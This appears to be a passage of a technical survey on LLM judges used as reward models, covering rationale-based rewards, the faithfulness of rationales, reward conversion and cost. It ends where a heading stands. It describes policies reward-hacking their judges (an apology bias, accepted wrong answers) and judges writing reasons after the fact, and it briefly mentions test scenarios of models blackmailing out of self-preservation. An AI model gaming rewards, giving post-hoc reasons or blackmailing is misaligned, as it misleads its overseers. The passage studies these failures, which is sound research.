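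The middle row of the table fits poorly with the claim that spurious correctness drives policies to degenerate. Training on verdicts raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9%, yet the policy trained with the resulting judge did slightly better than the policy trained with the original one.

The researchers also report that the share of HelpSteer3 verdicts that are right for the reference reason has a correlation of 0.95 with the policy's average score, compared with 0.37 for plain accuracy on the same dataset. For the six judges in the last table, the correlations are 0.90 and 0.81, so most of the reported difference seems to come from RRM-32B, the judge whose policy collapsed. Checking reasons looks useful for catching such a judge, but it may not rank ordinary judges much better than accuracy does.

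### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

A random guess between two responses is right half the time, so several teams make part of the reward depend on the rationale. Three of these methods compare the rationale with reference reasons, and the table shows how their rewards differ. For RM-NLHF, λ is the extra reward for an acceptable critique.

| Judgment | Verdict only | RationaleRM | R-Align | RM-NLHF |
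|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, all reasons match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| Right verdict, some reasons match | 1 | Between 0 and 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 1 + λ |
| Right verdict, no reasons match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three also get more training signal from easy pairs. GRPO gets no signal from a pair when every judgment receives the same reward, but scoring the reasons can give different rewards to judgments with equally correct verdicts.

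**RationaleRM** multiplies two rewards. One is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The other depends on which reasons match and how early the judge lists them:

$$R=R_{\text{outcome}}\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}P_k\,m_k$$

Here *n* is the number of human reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's *k*-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first *k* reasons that match. Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge lists five, and its first, second and fourth match. The sum is 1 + 1 + 3/4, and dividing it by 4 gives a reward of 0.69. If the third, fourth and fifth reasons had matched instead, the sum would be 1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5, and the reward would be 0.36. The judge therefore learns to put the important reasons first.

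Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with the product reward and, for comparison, with the verdict-only reward. On JudgeBench, the product reward raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 70.0 to 79.1 and the 30-billion-parameter model's from 75.7 to 82.0. On RM-Bench, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points. Skywork's best scalar model had already reached 96.0 on RM-Bench, so the researchers are wrong to call the larger model's 87.1 state of the art.

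The effect on the reasons was larger. Rationale consistency was 0.25 before training, 0.21 after training on verdicts alone and 0.37 with the product reward. On creative writing, which was not in the training data, the figures were 0.24, 0.17 and 0.25, so the product reward mainly prevented a decline.

The verdict-only judge often praised one response without comparing it with the other. This was true of 17.8% of its reasons before training and 62.0% after verdict-only training, but close to zero with the product reward. The researchers suggest that the verdict-only judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. Careful checking takes effort and earns no extra reward, so training gradually removes it.

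Policies trained with the two larger judges also scored differently on Arena Hard. On its creative-writing prompts, the policy trained with the product-reward judge scored 69.1, and the policy trained with the other judge scored 62.0. On its hard prompts, they scored 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping margins of error.

**R-Align** uses a second judge during training. This second judge reads the pair, the reference explanation and the rationale, picks out the deciding factors in the reference, and accepts or rejects the rationale. The reward is

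$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the verdict is correct and the second judge accepts the rationale}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Lai and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, because Gemini 3 Pro would have been too expensive for so many checks and the two models' decisions agreed well. StepFun also used this kind of checker for its Step 3.5 Flash model. With the stricter reward, the 14-billion-parameter judge's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 fell to 29.2%, compared with 40.0% before training and 46.9% after training on verdicts alone. This version was also the most accurate of the three. But 29.2% of its correct verdicts still miss the reference reason, so a reviewer can't trust its explanations without checking them.

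**RM-NLHF** needs human critiques for only part of its training data. Wang and colleagues first compared ways of deciding whether a critique is sound, using 49 critiques they had labelled themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was correct, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. The cheaper GPT-5-mini went from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, but differences that large suggest that checking an explanation is difficult without a human critique for reference.

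For pairs without a human critique, a learned checker supplies the missing part of the reward. The checker is a scalar model that reads the prompt, both responses and the judge's critique, and predicts the total reward *M*, which lies between 0 and 1 + λ. A correct verdict then earns

$$R=1+\max(0,\,M-1)$$

If the checker predicts 1.3, the reward is 1.3. If it predicts 0.8, the judge still gets 1 for the verdict.

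The checker has to keep learning while the judge trains. A fixed checker became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed, and the judge trained with it did worse. Without the checker, rewarding critiques only where human critiques existed was worse than rewarding verdicts alone, probably because judgments of the same quality then received different rewards depending on whether the example had a human critique.

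With the checker, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4 over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6 for a judge rewarded only for verdicts. (The published average of 64.8 doesn't match the seven individual scores.) The first judge's critiques used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the other judge. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer.

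The researchers then trained a policy with each judge and used four language models to compare the policies' answers on Arena Hard. The policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of comparisons on average and lost 39.4%. Its lead was only about 5 points with two of the four graders, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Checking critiques made each training step 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% longer for the 32-billion-parameter judge.

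### Judging a rationale without a reference

Matching a reference can penalise a valid argument that nobody happened to write down. DECERT, from Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, avoids this by checking whether the rationale makes a good case for its own verdict. It breaks the rationale into separate claims and gives it three scores between 0 and 1:

- *Soundness* measures whether the evidence supports each claim. A claim counts as no stronger than the weakest claim it depends on.
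- *Coverage* measures how many of the important differences the rationale mentions. A language model lists up to six such differences beforehand, without seeing the rationale or the verdict.
- *Decision support* measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

DECERT calculates decision support as if every criterion the rationale leaves out favored the rejected response. For general requests, correctness and following instructions each have a weight of 0.30, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a rationale shows that A is better on correctness and instructions, but doesn't mention the other two criteria. DECERT counts both of those for B, so A's lead is 0.60 − 0.40, or 0.20. Leads range from −1 to 1, and DECERT rescales them to scores from 0 to 1, so this lead becomes 0.60. If the rationale had shown that the responses were equal on the other two criteria, the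 lead would be 0.60 and the score 0.80. A rationale that showed only that A was better on correctness would score 0.30, because B could still be better overall.

The overall quality *Q* is the geometric mean of the three scores, and the total combines it with the verdict:

$$Q=(S_{\text{soundness}}\,S_{\text{coverage}}\,S_{\text{support}})^{1/3},\qquad \text{total}=\frac{O+\lambda Q}{1+\lambda}$$

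*O* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Because λ is below 1, a correct verdict with a very poor rationale still ranks above a wrong verdict with a perfect one. A single low score reduces the geometric mean more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.43 and an ordinary average of 0.63.

Sun and colleagues used these totals to choose training examples, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. They collected eight judgments of each pair of responses, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They first trained their judges to imitate the best judgments, then used DPO to train them on about 8,000 pairs of better and worse judgments. In about 3,000 of those pairs, both judgments had the correct verdict and differed only in the quality of the rationale.

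| Judge | RM-Bench, verdict-only examples | RM-Bench, DECERT | JudgeBench, verdict-only examples | JudgeBench, DECERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3 | 67.0 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5 | 76.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

DECERT also made verdicts less dependent on the order of the two responses, although the training data contained no swapped pairs. On HelpSteer3, the share of pairs that the Llama judge got right in both orders rose from 45.2% before training to 60.0% after.

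DECERT brought the judge's reasons somewhat closer to human explanations, even though its training data included none. On a test like RationaleRM's, the judge scored 0.22 without the 3,000 rationale pairs and 0.26 with them. This gain makes it less likely that the judge only learned to pass DECERT's own checks, which are done by language models. The judge's ranking against other judges is harder to interpret. GRAM-R2 scores 69.8 on RM-Bench in this comparison and 85.7 in RationaleRM's, so the test settings must differ considerably.

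### Agreement is not cause

None of these scores shows that the rationale caused the verdict, even when the argument is logically complete. A judge could pick a response early, then write the reasons people usually give, and still do well on every test above.

In a failed experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded their judge for its reasons but not for its verdict, and it began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. Evidently a model can learn to write the right reasons without basing its verdict on them. Multiplying the two rewards makes both the reasons and the verdict agree with people, but doesn't guarantee that the verdict follows from the reasons.

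The gains in accuracy could come from better reasons producing better verdicts, or from the extra information in critiques. A critique identifies the actual error, while a preference label records only which response won. Training on critiques therefore teaches a model more about what to look for, and its verdicts could improve even if it decided before writing anything.

The strongest evidence in the DECERT paper comes from editing the responses. The researchers edited one response in each of about 1,000 pairs to change an important difference between the two, for example by removing an error, and checked whether the rationale changed accordingly. The Llama judge updated its assessment in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% afterwards. It repeated a claim that was no longer true in 34.0% of cases before training and 11.1% afterwards. So the rationale depends on the response, but this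 doesn't show that the verdict depends on the rationale. Sun and colleagues say that their tests don't establish that the rationales reflect the model's actual decision process.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) keeps the texts the same and changes the labels next to them. The judges compared summaries written by language models with summaries from older software that copies sentences from the source. The labels were hidden, correct, swapped or replaced by an official-looking badge with no information, so any consistent change had to come from the labels. Both verdicts and explanations shifted towards the labels. The researchers also measured how much the explanation changed when the verdict stayed the same. If swapping the labels changes the stated reasons but not the verdict, at least one of the two explanations was probably written to justify the verdict.

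The proposed remedy separates note-taking from scoring. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source. It can't change these notes afterwards, and it scores and ranks the summaries from the notes alone. Judges were much less sensitive to labels with this method than with ordinary judging, but a label could still have influenced the notes.

Experiments on judges' internal activations show why their written reasons may be incomplete. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) edited the activations of 41 judges while they ran. Copying in activations from a different input first changed the verdict reliably at a median of 58% of the way through the network's layers, but Mukherjee and Sitaram could read the verdict directly from the activations only at about 91%. Switching off components that carried position bias reduced the bias by a third to a half.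 A rationale that discusses only accuracy and clarity would leave out that bias.

The judges' activations also contained useful information that their verdicts didn't reflect. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse response looks better, 50 judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. Much of that came from surface features, since choosing the shorter response would score 79.9%. With length and eight other surface features removed, the classifier still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram show that the information is present and that changing the activations changes the verdict, but they don't claim that the judge used that particular information to decide.

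Another approach is to explain the judge's decision without using its rationale. The method in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) lists concepts that support a decision after "because" and concepts that count against it after "despite". A verifier then checks that each concept has a causal basis in the input. This gives a reviewer an explanation with some experimental support, but doesn't show whether the judge's own text is reliable.

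### Testing whether the rationale matters

The direct test is to change or remove a judge's rationale and see whether the verdict changes. Few published studies seem to do this. The nearest evidence is that RM-R1 beat a version trained to give only the answer. But this compares two separately trained models, and an average over thousands of pairs doesn't show that a particular stated reason decided a particular verdict.

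A method from work on reasoning models is suitable for checking whether a judge's explanation supports its verdict. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) remove a sentence from a model's reasoning, have the model rewrite the rest many times, and measure how often the outcome changes. In test scenarios where a model may resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did, even though a reader would naturally take them as the motive. The models weren't acting as judges, but a judge's stated reasons could be just as misleading.

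A builder can adapt the method with a few hundred judgments:

1. Cut each rationale just before it first states an overall preference, and have the judge finish it ten times. This shows how often the verdict changes by chance.
2. Remove the main reason and everything after it, and have the judge finish again. Discard continuations that bring the same reason back in other words.
3. Do the same with a minor remark, as a control.
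4. Replace the main reason with a false one of similar length that favours the other response.

If the verdict changes in 6% of cases by chance and in 7% when the main reason is removed, that reason probably had little effect on the decision. If removing it changes the verdict in 40% of cases, the reason mattered. The explanation has to be cut off before any statement of preference, because a judge that has already written "A is clearly better" will nearly always choose A, whatever reasons it gave.

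A judge that changes its verdict to follow a false reason added to its rationale is using the rationale, but it's failing to check it against the responses. A judge that notices the false reason and keeps its verdict may be better. Testing the effects of both true and false reasons separates these cases, since a good judge's verdict should change when a true and important reason is removed and stay the same when a false one is added.

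## Supplying rewards to a policy, and what it costs

Training a policy with GRPO requires a numerical reward for every response in a group. A scalar model returns these numbers directly, whereas a generative model returns text. A verdict such as "A is better" is enough to choose between two answers, but training requires a rule for converting such judgments into rewards, and a poor rule can lose most of the generative model's accuracy.

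### Converting judgments into rewards

The conversion that takes the least compute has the judge compare the policy's response, shown as A, with another response, shown as B. The reward is the probability the judge gives to the letter A as its verdict. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which B is the answer the policy gives when it picks its most probable token at every step.

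A judge that scores single responses allows a similar shortcut. It gives a probability to every possible score *s*, and the reward is the expected score:

$$r=\sum_s s\,P(s)$$

If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to scores of 6, 7 and 8, the reward is the expected score, 7.1. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the reward is 6.9. The most probable score is 7 in both cases, so using the written score as the reward would result in a tie.

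The other two conversions need only verdicts. For a win rate within the group, the judge compares every pair of responses, and each response's reward is its number of wins. For fixed references, the judge compares each response with one or more answers written before training, and the response's reward is the number of these answers it beats. The R-Align experiments used one such answer per prompt.

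Suppose the policy writes four responses, A to D, and the judge compares each pair eight times. It picks A over B by 7 votes to 1, B over C by 6 to 2, and C over A by 5 to 3. All three beat D by 8 to 0. The first three verdicts form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all of them. Suppose also that, of four fixed references, A beats all four, B beats three, C beats two and D beats none.

| Response | Wins in the group | Advantage | Wins after repair | Advantage | References beaten | Advantage |
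|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.58 | 3 | 1.34 | 4 | 1.18 |
| B | 2 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.45 | 3 | 0.51 |
| C | 2 | 0.58 | 1 | −0.45 | 2 | −0.17 |
| D | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.52 |

Counting wins ties A, B and C, so the only training signal is that D is worse. Wang and colleagues repair cycles by accepting verdicts in order from most to least lopsided and dropping any that contradict those already accepted. Here the program accepts A over B and then B over C. These place A above C, so the program drops the 5–3 verdict for C over A. The resulting order contradicts 8 of the 24 votes among A, B and C, and every other order contradicts at least 10.

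The repair also changes C's advantage from 0.58 to −0.45, so whether training encourages or discourages C depends on how the program treats one close vote. With a single judgment per pair, every vote would be 1–0 and the program would have no basis for choosing which verdict to drop. In the RRC experiments, leaving out the repair lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

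Fixed references can't produce a cycle, because the judge never compares the four responses with one another. But once every response beats every reference, all the rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. Win rates within the group avoid this problem, but four responses always share six wins, so the average reward stays flat throughout training and can't show whether the policy is improving.

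### How much the conversion matters

RRC stands for ranking-based reward construction. The paper tests these conversions on the same policy. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model from Llama 3.2 3B on the 40,500 preference pairs in HelpSteer3. The generative model ranked responses clearly better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They then trained both kinds of reward model from Llama 3.1 8B and used each to train a Llama 3.1 8B policy with GRPO.

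AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and a language model compares the policy's answer to each one with GPT-4's. The policy won 27.4% of these comparisons before reinforcement learning.

| Source of the reward | 3B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdict probability | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Verdict probability, without a rationale | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| Wins in a group of eight | 36.4 | 38.7 |
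| Wins against eight references | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Wins against eight references, eight votes each | 37.5 | 41.3 |

With the 3-billion-parameter models, the generative judge's advantage shrinks to 0.9 points when verdict probabilities serve as rewards. The margin of error on 805 prompts is about three points, so a gap this small could be due to chance. With the same judge, rewards based on wins add four to five points.

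The paper's headline gain, from 35.8% to 41.3%, comes from two changes. Switching from probabilities to wins against references gives 39.4%, and taking eight votes on every comparison adds the other 1.9 points. With voting, the method needs 64 judgments per response, while the probability method needs one.

Comparing a response with several different answers evidently gives the policy more information than comparing it repeatedly with the same one. Extra judging alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers gave the probability method as many judgments as the ranking methods, the policy trained with the 3-billion-parameter judge reached 32.8% with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities.

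The comparison with the scalar model is less even, because the generative model was trained on the annotators' written comments as well as their labels, while the scalar model had only the labels. The paper also leaves out an easy control, ranking within each group by scalar score and using the ranks as rewards. Some of the benefit may come from the even spacing of ranks, which a scalar model could supply without extra compute.

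### Why verdict probabilities collapse after reasoning

If a judge's rationale concludes that A answers the question and B doesn't, the judge is almost certain to output the letter A. The verdict may have been uncertain before the judge wrote the rationale, but that uncertainty was about which rationale it would write.

The probability that the judge picks A, before it writes anything, is an average over all the rationales *z* it could write:

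$$P(A)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(A\mid z)$$

If the judge would pick A in seven runs out of ten, its real probability for A is about 0.7, but a single run gives a probability near 0.99 or near 0.01. Removing the rationale keeps the probabilities spread out, but it also removes the reasoning that made the judge accurate.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on a judge that reasons about one response at a time. The probability of a favourable verdict was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%, leaving 11.7% in between.

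GRPO makes the problem worse by dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose four responses all win their comparisons, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. The difference of 0.01 is probably meaningless, but the first three responses get advantages of 0.58 and the last gets −1.73, the same as if three had won and one had lost. An expected score read after a long rationale has the same weakness, because the rationale usually determines the score too.

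Averaging over many rationales should recover the missing uncertainty, and Zhang and colleagues' verifier averaged 32 checks per solution. But in the RRC experiment, averaged probabilities did worse than majority votes. The reference in that experiment was the policy's own most probable answer, which changes as the policy improves. Even an accurate estimate of the probability of beating that single answer may provide too little information.

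### Step 3.5 Flash

StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a fixed-reference system used to train a production model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of which are active for each token. Programs and answer-checking models supply the rewards when an answer can be checked. For other requests, a generative judge reasons about the policy's response and a fixed reference, then gives its confidence that the response would beat the reference. StepFun converts this confidence into a win rate with the Bradley-Terry formula.

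The system controls length by lowering the confidence of overlong responses before converting it to a win rate. If the confidence works like a difference between two Bradley-Terry scores, a value of 1.0 gives a win rate of 0.73, and a penalty of 0.5 would reduce that to 0.62. At a confidence of 4.0, the same penalty lowers the win rate only from 0.98 to 0.97, so a very good answer loses little by being long. Responses with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get no reward.

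StepFun trains the judge on preference pairs with a loss like the one for scalar models. A second model, MetaRM, reduces the judge's training reward when the judge reaches the right verdict by faulty reasoning, which is the idea behind R-Align. After 200 steps of policy training on an internal model, scores were 0.5 to 3 points higher on every benchmark when the judge had been trained with MetaRM. StepFun's report shows that a generative judge is practical at this scale, but it doesn't show whether the judge is worth the extra compute, because StepFun didn't compare the system with a scalar model.

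### RLLM and its comparison with scalar rewards

Meta's *RLLM* (Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues) trained a judge for one particular policy, Qwen3-1.7B. The policy wrote 16 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and GPT-OSS-120B marked them right or wrong. *RLLM* used the J1 method to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on 18,774 of these answers. The judge then scored the policy's answers to 3,000 problems whose solutions a rule-based checker can't verify, without seeing reference answers.

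The table shows the policy's average over five mathematics competitions. "Prompted" means that the judge had no special training in judging.

| Reward model | Kind | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 35.2 |
| Athene, 8B | Scalar | 29.8 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama, 8B | Scalar | 36.0 |
| AceMath, 7B | Scalar | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, prompted | Generative | 35.7 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B, prompted | Generative | 38.8 |
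| Qwen3, 32B, prompted | Generative | 41.9 |
| Qwen3, 32B, trained with J1 | Generative | 43.4 |

The paper's main comparison, 43.4 against 36.1, is between a 32-billion-parameter judge and a scalar model less than a quarter of its size. The smallest judge is better evidence that reasoning helps, because it is the same model as the policy and has far fewer parameters than any of the scalar models, yet the policy trained with it scored 2.7 points higher than the best policy trained with a scalar model. The policy trained with the larger Llama judge did better than the one trained with Athene but slightly worse than those trained with the other two scalar models, so a judge probably has to be good at mathematics for its written reasoning to help much.

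Unlike the scalar models, the trained judge also had the advantage of learning from the policy's own answers. Whitehouse and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter judge on answers from Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-8B instead. Policies trained with these judges averaged 41.1 and 40.4, slightly below the average with the prompted judge. Matching the judge to the policy therefore added two to three points, and it might have helped a scalar model too.

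J1 training raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on the policy's answers from 70.3% to 81.1%, but raised the policy's average score by only 1.5 points. The researchers attribute the small gain partly to groups of answers that are all right or all wrong.

On chat, the scalar model was much closer. The policy trained on 1,000 WildChat prompts, with an untrained Qwen3-1.7B comparing its responses in pairs. Its length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 was 43.9, compared with 43.0 when Skywork-V2 supplied the rewards. On Arena Hard's difficult prompts, the scores were 8.5 with Qwen and 6.0 with Skywork-V2. On the creative-writing prompts, they were 14.7 with Qwen, 8.4 with Skywork-V2 and 15.8 with Athene, another scalar model.

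Even that lead depended on many comparisons. When the judge scored each response individually, the policy got 40.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.3 on the difficult prompts, both lower than with Skywork-V2.

### Counting the cost of one training step

StepFun's batch for preference tasks has 4,096 responses, eight for each of 512 prompts. A scalar model scores each one in a single pass and generates no text. For a generative judge, the table uses an assumed length of 1,000 tokens per judgment, which is typical of the judges described so far.

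| Source of the reward | Judgments in one step | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 4,096 scores | None |
| One response at a time, or one fixed reference | 4,096 | 4.1 million |
| One response in each group as the reference, both orders | 7,168 | 7.2 million |
| Every pair, one order | 14,336 | 14.3 million |
| Every pair, both orders | 28,672 | 28.7 million |
| Eight references, eight votes each | 262,144 | 262 million |

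If the policy's responses also average 1,000 tokens, they total 4.1 million tokens. The generative judge that uses the fewest tokens therefore doubles the text that the step has to generate, and comparing every pair in both orders multiplies it by eight.

Comparing every pair in a group of *m* responses takes *m*(*m* − 1)/2 judgments. This is 28 for a group of eight, 120 for sixteen and 2,016 for sixty-four, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of judgments. Wang and colleagues' formula is quadratic, although they describe the growth as *m* log *m*. With a fixed set of references, the number of judgments grows only in proportion to the group, but it is lower than for all pairs only when there are fewer than (*m* − 1)/2 references. The main RRC experiments use eight responses and eight references, so the reference method takes 64 judgments per prompt, compared with 28 for all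 pairs.

Whitehouse and colleagues tried reducing the number of judgments by comparing each response in a group with one randomly chosen reference response from that group. With eight responses, judging each pair in both orders takes 14 judgments, compared with 56 for all pairs. The resulting policy scored 41.0 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.1 using single scores and 43.9 using all pairs.

Token counts are an imperfect measure of how long a judgment takes. A model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token it reads or writes, but it can read a whole response at once and has to write tokens one at a time. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge takes 0.12 seconds to give an immediate verdict and 27 seconds when it reasons first, about 230 times as long. Servers narrow this gap by generating many judgments at the same time.

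Good scheduling narrows the gap further. In the RRC training runs, eight copies of the judge ran in parallel, and judging overlapped with policy updates. With the 8-billion-parameter reward models, the runs took 8.2 hours with the scalar model, 10.5 with verdict probabilities and 13.2 with group wins. The reference method took only 10.6 hours, which is hard to reconcile with its larger number of judgments, so that figure is not a reliable basis for a budget.

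### Reasoning only when the quick verdict is unsure

Many pairs don't need 27 seconds of reasoning. Wu and colleagues built a single model that can judge a pair with or without long reasoning. It first gives an immediate verdict, A or B. Training makes the probabilities of those two letters behave like a pair of Bradley-Terry scores. If the verdict is uncertain, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which makes the model reason at length and decide again. A second round of training with GRPO teaches the model this slower mode. The model can reuse its processing of the prompt, so switching modes adds little computation.

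The program triggers reasoning only when two signs of uncertainty appear together: the probabilities of A and B are close, and the model gives noticeable probability to other tokens. The thresholds are the averages of these values over training pairs that the model judged correctly.

| 8-billion-parameter judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdicts only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
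| Reasoning every time | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Reasoning when unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| Tokens saved | 39.1% | 22.3% | 6.2% | 22.5% |

The selective version keeps the accuracy of full reasoning while generating 22.5% fewer tokens, and cuts the average time per judgment from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds. Across 14,632 test cases, reasoning could have corrected 1,523 of the wrong immediate verdicts, and the program sent 1,459 of those for reasoning.

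Reasoning also makes some correct verdicts wrong. In 18.1% of JudgeBench cases, the immediate verdict was right but the reasoned one was wrong. Always choosing the better mode for each case would give 90.3% accuracy, so better routing could improve accuracy as well as reduce computation.

The savings in policy training will probably be closer to JudgeBench's 6% than to RewardBench's 39%, because a GRPO group, like a JudgeBench pair, consists of one model's answers to the same question. The verdicts may also get less certain as training makes the policy's responses more alike.

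*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu et al., 2025) uses a scalar model to predict the difference in reward between two responses, and has a judge such as DeepSeek-R1 compare them when that prediction is unreliable. The scalar model predicts differences because ordinary scalar scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so scores from several such models can differ even when there is no uncertainty.

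An uncertain prediction can mean that the two responses are about equally good. People would disagree about such a pair too, and a stronger judge has little to add. It can also mean that the pair is unlike the training data, and there a judge that copes better with unfamiliar text should help. Xu and colleagues therefore measure unfamiliarity:

$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here φ is the list of numbers the model uses to represent the pair, and λ is a scaling factor. The matrix Σ has large values in directions that the training pairs seldom covered. *u* is close to 1 for a familiar pair, and any pair whose *u* is above a chosen threshold goes to the judge.

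The predicted differences are enough for policy training, because a response's advantage can be its average difference from the others in its group. Suppose the scalar model puts A ahead of B, C and D by 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5. A's advantage is then 0.93. If the comparison with C is unfamiliar and the judge picks C, the 0.9 is replaced by a large difference in C's favour, say −2. A's advantage falls to −0.03, so one call to the judge can stop training from reinforcing A.

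Sending the judge the unfamiliar pairs improved accuracy and the trained policy more than sending it the same number of random pairs. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, scored 78.9% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, far above Skywork's 2024 scalar model, but the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 has since scored higher, which weakens the case for using R1. A router helps only while the judge is better than the scalar model on the pairs it receives.

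*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures doubt more simply. It has the model write several short answers in parallel and accepts the most common one if at least 80% agree. About 58% of the paper's benchmark samples passed this test and needed no long reasoning.

All three methods leave a model's confident errors uncorrected, because they bring in help only when the model is uncertain. A policy in training may learn to produce the responses that cause these errors.

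### When a scalar model is the better buy

For general chat, a scalar model trained on good data is usually the better choice for the compute it uses. In the RLLM experiments, training with Skywork-V2 came within a point of training with the generative judge on AlpacaEval 2. Skywork-V2 needed one quick pass per response, while the judge needed 56 comparisons per prompt. The RRC results favour the generative judge by a wider margin, but the scalar model there was trained on only about 40,000 pairs.

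A scalar model also makes sense when the available judge can't solve the tasks it has to grade. The prompted Llama judge wrote out its reasoning for every mathematics answer, but the policy trained with it was no better than those trained with Skywork-V2 or AceMath. A generative judge will probably bring little benefit for the money if the budget covers only one judgment per response and the verdict's probability is used as the reward.

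Training a scalar model on labels from reasoning models, as Skywork did, can capture some of the judge's skill up front, so the judge doesn't have to run at every step. This suits a team that plans many training runs, although the team will need fresh labels as its policy's responses change.

A generative judge is easiest to justify for difficult problems without checkable answers, provided that the judge is strong in the subject. The scalar models in the RLLM experiment barely improved the policy on such problems, so the compute they saved was of little benefit. Before choosing, a builder can test both kinds in a short trial with the same number of GPU-hours for each. The scalar run will complete more training steps, and the comparison should include those extra steps.

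## What policies learn when trained against each kind of judge

A short training run can miss the worst outcome, because a policy may need hundreds of steps to find a reward model's mistakes. Researchers have studied this for scalar models since 2022. Long training runs against reasoning judges are newer, and their results are harder to interpret.

### Over-optimisation of scalar models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for this research in 2022. They treated one reward model as the truth (the gold standard), trained other reward models (the proxies) on its labels, and optimised against the proxies. Both scores rose at first, but with more optimisation the gold standard's score levelled off and then fell while the proxy's kept rising. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they found that the gap between the two scores grows predictably with the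 strength of optimisation.

To see why the curve turns, suppose a policy's responses range in true quality from 2 to 8, and the reward model's errors are about one point. Rewarding high scores then mostly rewards quality. Once every response lies between 7 and 8, errors of the same size largely decide which response scores highest. Training will strengthen a habit that raises the score by two points and lowers quality by one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, so a policy could get a higher score by apologising.

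The early rise in true quality doesn't always happen. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K's school word problems, which have known answers, so correctness can be checked without a model. The judges saw no reference answer and wrote no reasoning. The reward was based on how strongly they favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the policy's answer was correct. The table shows results on 200 new problems before training and after 150 steps.

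| Policy | Qwen2.5 judge | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5B | 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5B | 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

Larger judges did less harm, but none produced a clear improvement. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller one gained 2.2, which could be chance, so the judges can't be the only reason for its lack of progress.

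In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly calculated 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the wrong total. A judge that wrote out the addition might have caught the mistake, but the experiment didn't include one.

### The Meta and Yale experiment

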